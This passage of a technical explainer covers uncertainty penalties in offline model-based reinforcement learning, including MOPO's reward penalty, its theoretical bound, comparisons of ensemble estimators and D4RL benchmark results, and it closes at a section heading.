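# Where to Place Uncertainty Penalties in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

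## What does a model-based agent learn, and how can each part be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a number it receives after each action. In the model-based form, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. This reduces the number of real-world trials it needs, but behaviour that works only because a prediction is wrong will fail in the real world. An uncertainty penalty guards against this by lowering the estimated value of behaviour about which the agent has little data. Designers can apply the penalty at several points in the training procedure, and at each point it misses some errors that it would catch at another.

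### States, actions, reward and value

A reinforcement-learning problem runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. For a simulated running robot, the state lists joint angles and speeds, the action sets the motors, and the reward is roughly the forward speed minus a charge for effort. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

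$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and if no reward exceeds 10, the discounted total cannot exceed $10/(1-0.9) = 100$.

The expected return from a state onwards is the value of that state, $V(s)$. The expected return from taking a particular action first, and following the policy afterwards, is $Q(s,a)$. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. Reward is what one step pays; value includes everything that comes later. One equation, the backup, ties them together (for an environment without randomness, to keep it short):

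$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

A model-based agent learns an approximation of every term on the right. The dynamics model, written $\hat T$, predicts the next state. The reward head predicts the immediate reward, often as another output of the same network. The value head, or critic, estimates $V$ or $Q$. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that model-based reinforcement learning often reserves the term "world model" for the dynamics model and reward head together, while the rest of AI research uses it more loosely.

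The dynamics model and the reward head train on the next states and rewards recorded in a dataset. Datasets don't record $V(s')$, the value of the next state, so the value head trains on a target that includes its own estimate of that value. This is called bootstrapping, and it means that an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for earlier states.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

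An agent that learns online keeps acting in the real environment while it trains. If it overrates an action, it will eventually try that action, receive less reward than it expected, and add the result to its data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct itself this way. It receives a fixed set of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ recorded under some other policy, and must produce a good policy without further interaction with the environment. This is appealing in fields such as driving or medicine, where trial and error is risky or expensive and old records are plentiful.

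*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Sergey Levine and colleagues, describes the task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened had the agent acted differently from the policy in the data. This is difficult because of distributional shift. The networks train on one distribution of states and actions, but the finished policy visits another. Part of the shift arises because the new policy visits different states, and the rest comes from maximization. A search for the highest estimated return favours actions whose estimates are too high over those whose estimates are too low, so the resulting policy's estimated return is too high even if the errors average out to zero.

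Without a learned model, the backup needs values for actions that the new policy would take but the dataset never contains, and nothing trains those values. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the model-based remedy as letting the agent collect synthetic data at exactly those actions. The agent then has to rely on the model's predictions there. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, one of the first methods built for this setting, point out that additional data will never correct mistakes in an offline dynamics model. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) attributes this to the lack of exploration, which would let an online model's errors be corrected. The result is usually called model exploitation, in which the policy scores well in the learned model because the model is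 wrong.

### The training loop

Most methods in this field modify model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a procedure that *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced for online learning. MBPO's offline form has four steps.

1. Fit the model. Train several neural networks on the recorded transitions. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution, meaning a mean and a variance, over the next state and the reward.
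2. Imagine. Draw a state from the dataset, let the current policy choose an action, let one network picked at random predict the next state and the reward, and continue from the predicted state for $k$ steps. Store every step. Such an imagined sequence is a rollout.
3. Train the critic. Take a batch of stored steps, some real and most imagined, and move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$.
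4. Train the policy. Shift it towards the actions with the higher $Q$, then go back to step 2.

MBPO uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, for steps 3 and 4. The online version also keeps acting in the real environment and refits the model on the data it collects.

A rollout usually ends by truncation, which means it stops after $k$ steps and the critic's estimate for the last state stands in for the rewards after that. If the episode instead ends by termination, for example because the robot falls over, no reward follows and the target is $r$ alone.

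*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the dataset in this loop both trains the model, and so determines where the model is accurate, and supplies the states from which rollouts start. Every rollout therefore starts from a recorded state, and the further it runs, the more its states can differ from the recorded ones.

That is the practical case for short rollouts. The theoretical case took Janner and colleagues some work. Let $\eta$ be the policy's true return and $\hat\eta$ its return inside the model. Let $\epsilon_m$ bound the model's error, measured as total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), and let $\epsilon_\pi$ bound how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. For full-length rollouts they prove

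$$\eta \;\geq\; \hat\eta - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The squared term in the denominator makes the bound very loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10, the policy has not changed, and the model error is one percent. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound allows a gap of 18 between imagined and real return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting in experiments, it allows a gap of 1,980. Returns at that setting must lie between −1,000 and 1,000, so the gap could never exceed 2,000 anyway, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

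Branching short rollouts from real states gives a different bound, in which one part shrinks as the rollout length $k$ grows and another grows in proportion to $k$. Even this bound is best at $k = 0$, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues then trained models on one policy's data, tested them on the states of later policies, and found that the error grew more slowly with the change of policy when the model had more data. If the bound instead uses the model's error under the current policy, some $k$ above zero is best, provided that this error is low enough. The argument for rollouts therefore depends on an empirical finding about how well the model generalizes, and that finding has to hold again for each new dataset.

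In Janner and colleagues' online experiments on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what SAC reached after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a rollout length that rose from 1 to 15 during training worked best, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation on Hopper and did not find it. Returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. But these agents collected fresh data throughout training, so the result is weak evidence about agents that cannot.

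Yu and colleagues applied the loop to fixed datasets. They trained seven networks and kept the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each training batch held 256 steps, only 5 percent of them real, so the critic and the policy learned almost entirely from imagined data. They also ran the loop without any penalty on twelve standard datasets, using five-step rollouts on ten and one-step rollouts on the other two. The real data in the batch mattered surprisingly little, as the unpenalized loop did better without it on six of the twelve datasets.

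### Three ways for an error to enter

The backup makes it possible to say exactly how a wrong prediction becomes a wrong choice. Write hats for learned quantities, and let $V$ be the true value under the current policy. The agent computes $\hat r + \gamma \hat V(\hat s')$ where the truth is $r + \gamma V(s')$. Adding and subtracting $\gamma V(\hat s')$ splits the difference into three parts:

$$\hat Q - Q = \underbrace{(\hat r - r)}_{\text{reward head}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,[V(\hat s') - V(s')]}_{\text{dynamics model}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,[\hat V(\hat s') - V(\hat s')]}_{\text{value head}}$$

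Any error in the reward head's prediction is added in full to $Q$. If the head predicts 6 when the true reward is −6, $Q$ is 12 too high, even if the rest of the agent is accurate.

An error in the predicted next state matters only through its effect on the value estimate. If a model predicts the wrong position for a robot's foot, the error is harmless as long as both positions are equally good, even if they are far apart. Near the edge of a cliff, a tiny error can change the estimate a lot. Prediction error, which step 1 trains the networks to reduce, is therefore only a rough measure of how much a model's mistakes distort the value estimate.

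The value-head term remains even when the reward and next state are predicted perfectly, because the estimated value of that state can still be wrong. Repeated updates also spread this error to earlier states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a value that is 25 too high adds 22.5 to the estimate one step earlier, 20.25 to the one before that, and so on back along every path that leads there. As Sims and colleagues explain, the policy step then turns scattered errors into systematic overestimation, because it keeps selecting actions that lead to the most inflated values, and those values are used in the next round of targets.

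Errors in the three parts can also cancel, so an agent may be right by luck. Designers cannot count on this, because maximization selects the cases where the errors add up to an overestimate.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

To be careful where data are scarce, an agent needs a way to detect the scarcity. It usually uses an ensemble, which is several copies of a network that start from different random weights. In MBPO, each copy also trains on its own random resample of the data. (Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping a value.) Where the dataset holds many similar transitions, all the copies must fit them, so they make similar predictions. Elsewhere the data don't constrain the predictions, so they diverge. The spread of the predictions is called ensemble disagreement.

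Disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as the roll of a die, and it stays however much the agent records. Janner and colleagues assign the two to different parts of the model. The variance that each single network outputs stands for the noise, and the differences among the networks stand for the missing data. If $N$ networks predict means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ for some quantity, the variance of the pooled prediction is

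$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2 ,$$

with the noise in the first sum and the disagreement in the second. A well-recorded die gives a large first sum and almost nothing in the second. A deterministic machine in a state that nobody recorded ought to do the reverse.

In practice the split is less clean, because a network also predicts the variance, and far from the data that prediction is as much a guess as any other. Yu and colleagues say that the predicted variance recovers the true noise in theory if the model is well specified. The distinction matters because a penalty on the first sum discourages actions whose outcomes are random with well-known odds, while a penalty on the second discourages actions whose outcomes the model has not learned well.

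Disagreement can also miss errors, and better training won't fix this. Copies that learn from the same wrong data will agree on the same wrong answer, and so will copies that extrapolate in the same way because they share an architecture. Low disagreement is evidence that the data settle the prediction, but not that the data are correct.

An ensemble can consist of dynamics models, reward heads, or critics, and the states and actions on which its members disagree may differ among the three.

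### D4RL: the datasets and the scores

Nearly all experiments in this literature use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets and tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released together with simulators for testing the finished policies. The part that matters most here has three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which earn reward by moving forward. For each robot the datasets differ in who collected them:

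- random: one million steps from a policy with random initial weights;
- medium: one million steps from a policy that SAC had trained part of the way;
- medium-replay: everything that the SAC agent recorded on its way to the medium level, about 100,000 steps for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 200,000 for Hopper (some papers call this set "mixed");
- medium-expert: two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

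A medium dataset is narrow because a single policy produced all of it, so a model trained on it has few examples of other behavior. A medium-replay dataset is smaller but more varied, because it contains data from many successive policies, good and bad.

Scores are normalized, because raw returns differ greatly between robots:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

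A score of 0 matches the average return of uniformly random actions, and 100 matches that of an expert, which for these three robots is a SAC agent trained online. Some scores fall below 0 and others exceed 100. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for random and 12,135.0 for expert, a range of 12,415.18. Yu and colleagues report an average return of 5,598.4 for unpenalized MBPO on HalfCheetah medium-replay, which is 5,878.58 above random and gives a score of 47.3. The formula uses returns from the simulator, never from the learned model, and they are undiscounted even though agents train with a discount.

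Fu and colleagues' results suggest how much new experience can help. SAC scores 100 on HalfCheetah when it can act in the environment. When it learns only from the medium dataset, it scores −4.3, which is worse than random actions, although imitating the recorded actions scores 36.1.

A model helps, but not reliably. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, MBPO without any penalty beat offline SAC on eleven of the twelve datasets but beat plain imitation on only seven. On Hopper medium, it scored 4.9 and imitation scored 29.0. On HalfCheetah medium, it averaged 28.3 with a standard deviation of 22.7 over six training runs, so some runs went well and others failed. Penalties are supposed to fix this unevenness.

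Fu and colleagues note that D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth, so its tasks are a poor test of whether a penalty distinguishes random noise from gaps in the model's knowledge. They also warn against tuning a method by trying it in the simulator, which a truly offline user could not do, and set aside separate tasks for tuning, such as HalfCheetah, while keeping others, such as Hopper, for the final test. Yu and colleagues nonetheless searched over rollout lengths and penalty sizes for each dataset and reported the best final performance. Such scores show how well a method can perform with the right settings, which someone with only a dataset would have to guess.

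### A five-action example

The benchmark mixes all three kinds of error, so it is hard to tell from a score which kind a penalty has caught. An invented example can separate them. The one below has numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and it is used for every penalty placement.

An agent chooses once among five actions. The discount factor is 0.9, every reward is between -10 and 10, and the lowest true value of any next state is 0.

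| Action | Learned reward | Learned next value | Learned Q | True reward | True next value | True Q | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Gap | 1 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | dynamics, 3 |
| Unlabelled | 6 | 10 | 15 | −6 | 10 | 3 | reward, 4 |
| Mislabelled | 6 | 10 | 15 | −6 | 10 | 3 | none |
| Edge | 1 | 30 | 28 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | value, 13 |

The dataset covers Road well, and everything the agent has learned about it is correct. Gap is a jump that the dataset does not contain. The model predicts that the agent lands on the far side, in a state that would be worth 20, but the agent actually falls and ends in a state worth 0. The dynamics ensemble's predictions disagree about the landing.

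The action Unlabelled leads to a familiar state, but the dataset rarely records its reward. The reward head predicts 6 when the true reward is −6, and its copies disagree. The reward head makes the same error on Mislabelled, but there the cause is that the dataset records the wrong reward many times. Every copy learns that wrong reward, so no disagreement appears anywhere.

For Edge, the model predicts both the reward and the next state correctly. However, rollouts reach that next state only at their last step, so its value is used as a target but never trained. The critics' estimates of this value vary widely and average 30, while the true value is 5.

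An agent without pessimism compares the values in the learned Q column and picks Edge, which has a learned value of 28 but gives the agent only 5.5. Road would have given it 10. No simple sanity check would have caught the error, because values up to 100 are possible under these rewards, so a value of 30 would not look unusual.

Suppose a designer corrects only the estimate for Edge. The agent then chooses Gap, which has the next highest estimate at 19, and gets 1, a worse result than before the correction. Correcting Gap as well leaves Unlabelled and Mislabelled tied at 15, and either one gives 3. The agent takes the Road only when all four estimates are below 10. An online agent would get there by itself after trying all four options and getting less than it predicted each time, as long as its new trials came with correct rewards. An offline agent gets there only if its penalties lower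 all four estimates enough, and a penalty based on disagreement can't do this for Mislabelled, where there is no disagreement.

Real problems are messier. One action can suffer from several errors at once, and disagreement is seldom exactly zero.

### Five places for pessimism

Each placement below changes one part of the loop. The survey by He covers the methods behind the first four, and Sims and colleagues proposed the method behind the fifth.

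- In the predicted reward (step 2): the agent subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each imagined reward before storing it. MOPO works this way.
- In the rollout (step 2): when the dynamics ensemble disagrees by more than a threshold, the rollout ends in an absorbing state with a strongly negative reward. This is the rule in MOReL.
- In the values of imagined data (step 3): an extra term in the critic's training lowers $Q$ on imagined state-action pairs and raises it on recorded ones, without any measure of uncertainty. COMBO is the main example.
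- In the model itself (step 1, which the agent repeats during training): the dynamics model trains to predict outcomes that are bad for the current policy while still fitting the data, as in RAMBO.
- In the value head (step 3): the agent keeps several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state as the target, as in RAVL.

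## What does penalizing the predicted reward protect against?

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) changes a single line of the training loop. When the model imagines a step, the agent stores the predicted reward minus a charge:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The function $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about that state and action, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of estimated error. Recorded transitions keep their real rewards, and the critic and the policy train as before. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the backup carries it to earlier states, and a path with several uncertain steps is penalized at each one. The penalty is finite, so a policy may still take a few risky steps if the later rewards outweigh the penalties. Yu and colleagues count this as a possible advantage over ending the rollout at the first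 uncertain step.

### From model error to a guarantee

The derivation begins with the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so only the dynamics can be wrong.

Let a policy $\pi$ run inside the model for its first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on, and call the expected return $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the real return $\eta$, and $W_\infty$ is the return in the model, $\hat\eta$. The returns $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in one transition only, which the environment produces in one case and the model predicts in the other. Up to that point both runs follow the model. After it both follow the real environment, so the rest of the run is worth the true value $V$ of whichever state comes next. Hence

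$$W_{j+1}-W_j=\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')].$$

Adding up all these differences cancels everything except the two ends, which is why the result has the name telescoping lemma:

$$\hat\eta-\eta=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{j}\gamma^{j}\,G(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

$\gamma G$ is the dynamics-model part of the error in $Q$, which is the discounted difference between $V(\hat s')$ and $V(s')$, averaged over random outcomes. The lemma sums this term along a path. It is exact, and it is convenient because the path runs through states that the policy visits inside the model, and the agent can generate as many of those as needed.

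The agent cannot compute $G$ itself, which contains both the true dynamics and the true value function, so it needs a bound. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, no value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and therefore

$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;d\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big).$$

The distance $d$ is the largest gap that the two distributions can produce in the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. It runs from 0 to 2 and equals twice the total variation. (Yu and colleagues' appendix treats the two as equal. If $u$ bounds plain total variation and rewards can be negative, $\lambda$ has to double.)

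If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as $d$ for every state and action, and $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then the penalty $\lambda u$ is always at least $\gamma|G|$. The penalized return in the model, $\tilde\eta$, therefore never exceeds the real return, so an agent that maximizes $\tilde\eta$ maximizes a lower bound on its real return.

The main theorem takes one more line. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalized return, let $\pi$ be any other policy, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. Then

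$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\pi)\;=\;\hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step holds because the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized return. The equality writes out the penalty. The last step uses the lemma in the other direction, since the model may also underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The learned policy's true return is therefore at least that of any policy, minus $2\lambda$ times that policy's accumulated uncertainty.

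If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, the model should be fairly accurate on the states and actions it visits, so the agent should do about as well as that policy or better. If $\pi$ is the best possible policy, how far the agent falls short of it depends on how uncertain the model is about the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. The inequality holds for every $\pi$ at once, so the designer need not decide in advance how far the agent may stray from the data.

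The guarantee is numerically as weak as Janner and colleagues' bound for full-length rollouts, because both contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. For example, if $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, then $\lambda=99$. If $u$ averages 0.01 per step along the path of $\pi$, the accumulated uncertainty is 1. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 198, close to the upper limit of 200 on any shortfall at these settings.

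### How large should λ be?

In theory, $\lambda$ should be 99 when rewards are at most 1, and larger in the benchmark tasks. An expert on HalfCheetah collects a reward of about 12,135 over a 1,000-step episode, or about 12 per step, so the prescribed $\lambda$ is near 1,200. Yu and colleagues used 1 on eight of their twelve datasets, and values between 0.5 and 5 on the other four.

The theoretical and practical values of $\lambda$ are in different units. The theoretical one multiplies a distance between probability distributions that cannot exceed 2, while the practical one multiplies a standard deviation in the (rescaled) units of the state. The simulators in these tasks are deterministic, but the model outputs a Gaussian, which gives zero probability to any single point. The distance $d$ between the two is therefore always 2, however good the prediction. A valid $u$ would have to be 2 everywhere,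 so at $\lambda=99$ every action would be penalized by 198 per step. That penalty satisfies the theorem, but it changes no decision as long as episodes have the same length.

Yu and colleagues avoid this in a second version, which measures error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For two deterministic predictions, this is the distance between the predicted and the actual state, so a near miss counts as a small error. But this version requires a new assumption, that the value function changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, and $\lambda$ becomes $\gamma L_v$. Near a cliff edge $L_v$ is very large, and in general nobody can check it from a dataset.

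Later theory has not removed the difficulty. *WOMBET* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) restates the lower bound for an agent that plans inside a learned model and requires $\lambda\ge L_v$ in its undiscounted setting, but it assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is never smaller than the model's error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their $u$ has no such guarantee, so they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune, making it larger if $u$ understates the true error and smaller if $u$ overstates it.

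The five-action example shows how the choice of $\lambda$ affects which actions the agent prefers. Take the dynamics disagreement of 3 at Gap as $u$. The model predicts a landing worth 20 and the real one is worth 0, so the discounted error is 18, and $\lambda$ would have to be 6 for the penalty to cover it. With $\lambda=5$, Gap falls from 19 to 4. That is above its true value of 1, so the penalized value is no longer a lower bound, but it is well below Road's 10, so the agent still prefers the road to the jump. Any $\lambda$ above 3 keeps Gap below Road, though someone who has only the dataset can't determine that threshold. At $\lambda=1$, the most common setting in the original experiments, Gap falls only to 16 and ranks second.

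### The estimator measures predicted spread

Many descriptions of MOPO get its $u$ wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic, estimated by ensemble disagreement. *UNIQ* (2026) likewise lists MOPO among methods that penalize disagreement. But the formula in Yu and colleagues' algorithm is

$$u(s,a)=\max_{i=1,\dots,N}\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F ,$$

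where $\Sigma_i$ holds the standard deviations that network $i$ predicts for its own output, and the norm combines them into one number. Each network states how uncertain it is, and the agent takes the largest answer. The networks' mean predictions, whose spread is the disagreement, do not appear in the formula at all.

Disagreement between the networks and MOPO's $u$ can differ widely. Suppose five networks predict that a jump ends at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Disagreement is about 2.8, and MOPO's $u$ is 0.1. Now suppose all five predict the roll of a die with plenty of recorded rolls, each giving a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7. Disagreement is zero, and MOPO's $u$ is 1.7. MOPO can therefore penalize a die roll whose odds the networks have learned perfectly far more than a jump on which they contradict each other. In the five-action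 example, MOPO's own estimator would penalize Gap heavily only if at least one network also predicted a wide spread there.

The confusion is understandable because Yu and colleagues wanted an estimator that captures both kinds of uncertainty, and they do train an ensemble. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted this family of penalties as aleatoric, as epistemic, and as both. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original formula, the maximum predicted standard deviation, and warns that penalty coefficients need careful tuning.

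The formula probably works on D4RL because the environments there are deterministic. A network trained to give the recorded outcomes high probability learns a standard deviation that matches the typical size of its prediction errors. Those errors would include any noise in the environment, but without noise they come entirely from the network, so the "aleatoric" output becomes an estimate of model error, at least near the data.

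### Which estimator tracks the model's errors?

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly. It compared MOPO's formula, which it labels "Max Aleatoric", with five alternatives that the agent can compute from the same ensemble. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on others from the same robot. In the other, they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' imagined steps in the simulator to see where each step really led. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's estimate and the true prediction error, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

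| Estimator | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two mean predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the pooled prediction | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
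| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The pooled estimators, which add predicted noise and disagreement, do slightly better than MOPO's formula and pure disagreement, so the distinction that the textbooks get wrong makes little practical difference on these deterministic tasks. The columns differ more than these estimators do. On HalfCheetah, every useful estimator drops by about 0.2 when the test states come from policies that exploit the model, which are the states the penalty is meant for.

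Lu and colleagues also tested how well each estimator detects the worst errors. The good ones separate the worst 1 percent of steps from the rest quite well (an area under the curve of 0.92 or 0.93, where 0.5 is chance). But their average precision is only 0.20 to 0.27, so at a typical threshold most of the steps they flag are not among the worst. The penalty therefore also lowers the reward for many predictions that were fine.

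The same estimators are worse at detecting steps far from the data than at detecting large prediction errors. For the top 10 percent, the area under the curve is about 0.90 for prediction error and below 0.80 for distance. Some steps far from the data therefore get a low penalty, which is desirable if the model generalizes there. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may get their advantage from imagined steps that are new but still accurate. A low penalty is also not a reliable sign that the agent is near its data.

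The best $\lambda$ also depends on the estimator. A maximum over networks tends to grow with each network added, so a $\lambda$ tuned for seven networks may not suit twelve. The pooled standard deviation stays fairly stable as networks are added. When Lu and colleagues searched over estimator, $\lambda$, rollout length and number of networks together, the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 on Walker2d random to 39.08 on Hopper medium-expert. The best settings used a pooled estimator on nine of the twelve datasets and MOPO's estimator on the other three.

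The most striking case is Hopper medium-expert, where Lu and colleagues' run of MOPO with its original range of settings scored 24.9. With the same estimator, a $\lambda$ of 39.08, twelve networks and rollouts of 43 steps, it scored 105.8. Several settings changed at once, so the whole gain can't be attributed to $\lambda$, but the long rollouts probably depend on the high penalty. Lu and colleagues found that errors along a rollout often spike and then subside, rather than growing steadily. If the penalty is large at the spikes, the steps after them remain usable.

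This search also relied on scores from the real environment, so Lu and colleagues tried a version that needs no tuning per dataset. It uses the pooled standard deviation and 20-step rollouts, and adjusts $\lambda$ during training to meet one fixed constraint on the penalty. Its average score was 43 percent higher than MOPO's when MOPO was tuned separately for each dataset. This result is more useful than the search's to someone who has only a dataset.

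An ensemble may not be necessary. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) replaced it with a single model that predicts the parts of the next state one after another, each conditioned on the ones before. The paper used that model's predicted standard deviation as $u$, which is MOPO's formula with an ensemble of one. The single model scored 67.0 on Hopper medium, against 14.1 for an ensemble, and 70.6 on medium-replay, against 29.0. The two were level on random. The ensemble used whichever of three estimators worked best.

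Benechehab and colleagues explain this by calibration, meaning that the predicted spread matches the size of the actual errors. They suggest that each network in the ensemble already predicted a reasonable spread, and that pooling the networks added their disagreement to it, so the total overstated the error. On the random and medium-expert datasets, the single model was worse than the ensemble at predicting ten steps ahead. Yet its policies scored about the same as the ensemble's on random and twice as high on medium-expert, perhaps because the critic trains on one step at a time. The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, with large differences between runs, and the researchers selected each agent by its best real return during training. The results show that signals other than ensemble disagreement can work, but they are too limited to justify abandoning ensembles.

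### Tasks for which nobody collected the data

A penalty that only kept the agent close to its data would be of limited use, since imitation does that too. Yu and colleagues therefore built two tasks in which the recorded behaviour does not suit the goal. They trained an agent to run forward, kept all the data it recorded over a million steps, and recomputed the rewards for a different goal. In halfcheetah-jump, the robot must jump as high as possible while running. In ant-angle, the four-legged robot must run at 30 degrees to the direction it learned to run in.

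On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO reached an average return of 4016.6, compared with 2971.4 for MBPO without the penalty and 1808.6 for the best episode in the data. On ant-angle, MOPO reached 2530.9 and MBPO 13.6, while the best recorded episode scored 2311.9. The penalty prevented total failure on ant-angle, but MOPO beat the best recorded episode by only 9 percent. BRAC-v, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded one, also slightly exceeded that episode, with 2333.

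Yu and colleagues then varied only the penalty. The spread is one standard deviation over three to six training runs.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MBPO) | 5598 ± 1285 | 1022 ± 586 | 2971 ± 1262 | 14 ± 65 |
| None (MOPO, penalty off) | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
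| Ensemble disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| True prediction error | 6984 ± 148 | not available | 3819 ± 136 | not available |

On HalfCheetah medium-replay, switching the penalty off left the average return unchanged and only made the runs less consistent. The dataset is varied and was collected for the same task, so there was little for a penalty to prevent. On halfcheetah-jump, the two unpenalized rows are for nearly the same method, yet their returns differ by almost 4,000, and one has a spread of 5,625. Comparing 4016.6 with 2971.4 is therefore an unreliable way to measure how much the penalty adds to the average. There is much clearer evidence that the penalty makes the runs far more consistent.

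Penalizing predicted spread scored higher on average than penalizing disagreement on both relabelled tasks, but each lead (275 on ant-angle, about 440 on halfcheetah-jump) is slightly smaller than one standard deviation of the disagreement runs, so neither is certain. Replacing the largest predicted standard deviation with the average one made little difference (4140.6 against 4166.3 in a separate test). A penalty equal to the model's true prediction error did slightly worse on halfcheetah-jump than the heuristic. Prediction error is only a proxy for the effect on value, so measuring it perfectly need not produce the best policy.

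The benefit also disappears when the task is too far from the recorded data. When Yu and colleagues turned the ant's target further from the recorded direction, MOPO averaged 2571 at 45 degrees, where the best recorded episode scored 3169. At 60 degrees it averaged 841, about the same as the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees it scored −503. A penalty can stop the agent from pursuing a predicted jump that the data do not support, but it can't supply the missing knowledge of how to jump.

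### The penalty on a real robot

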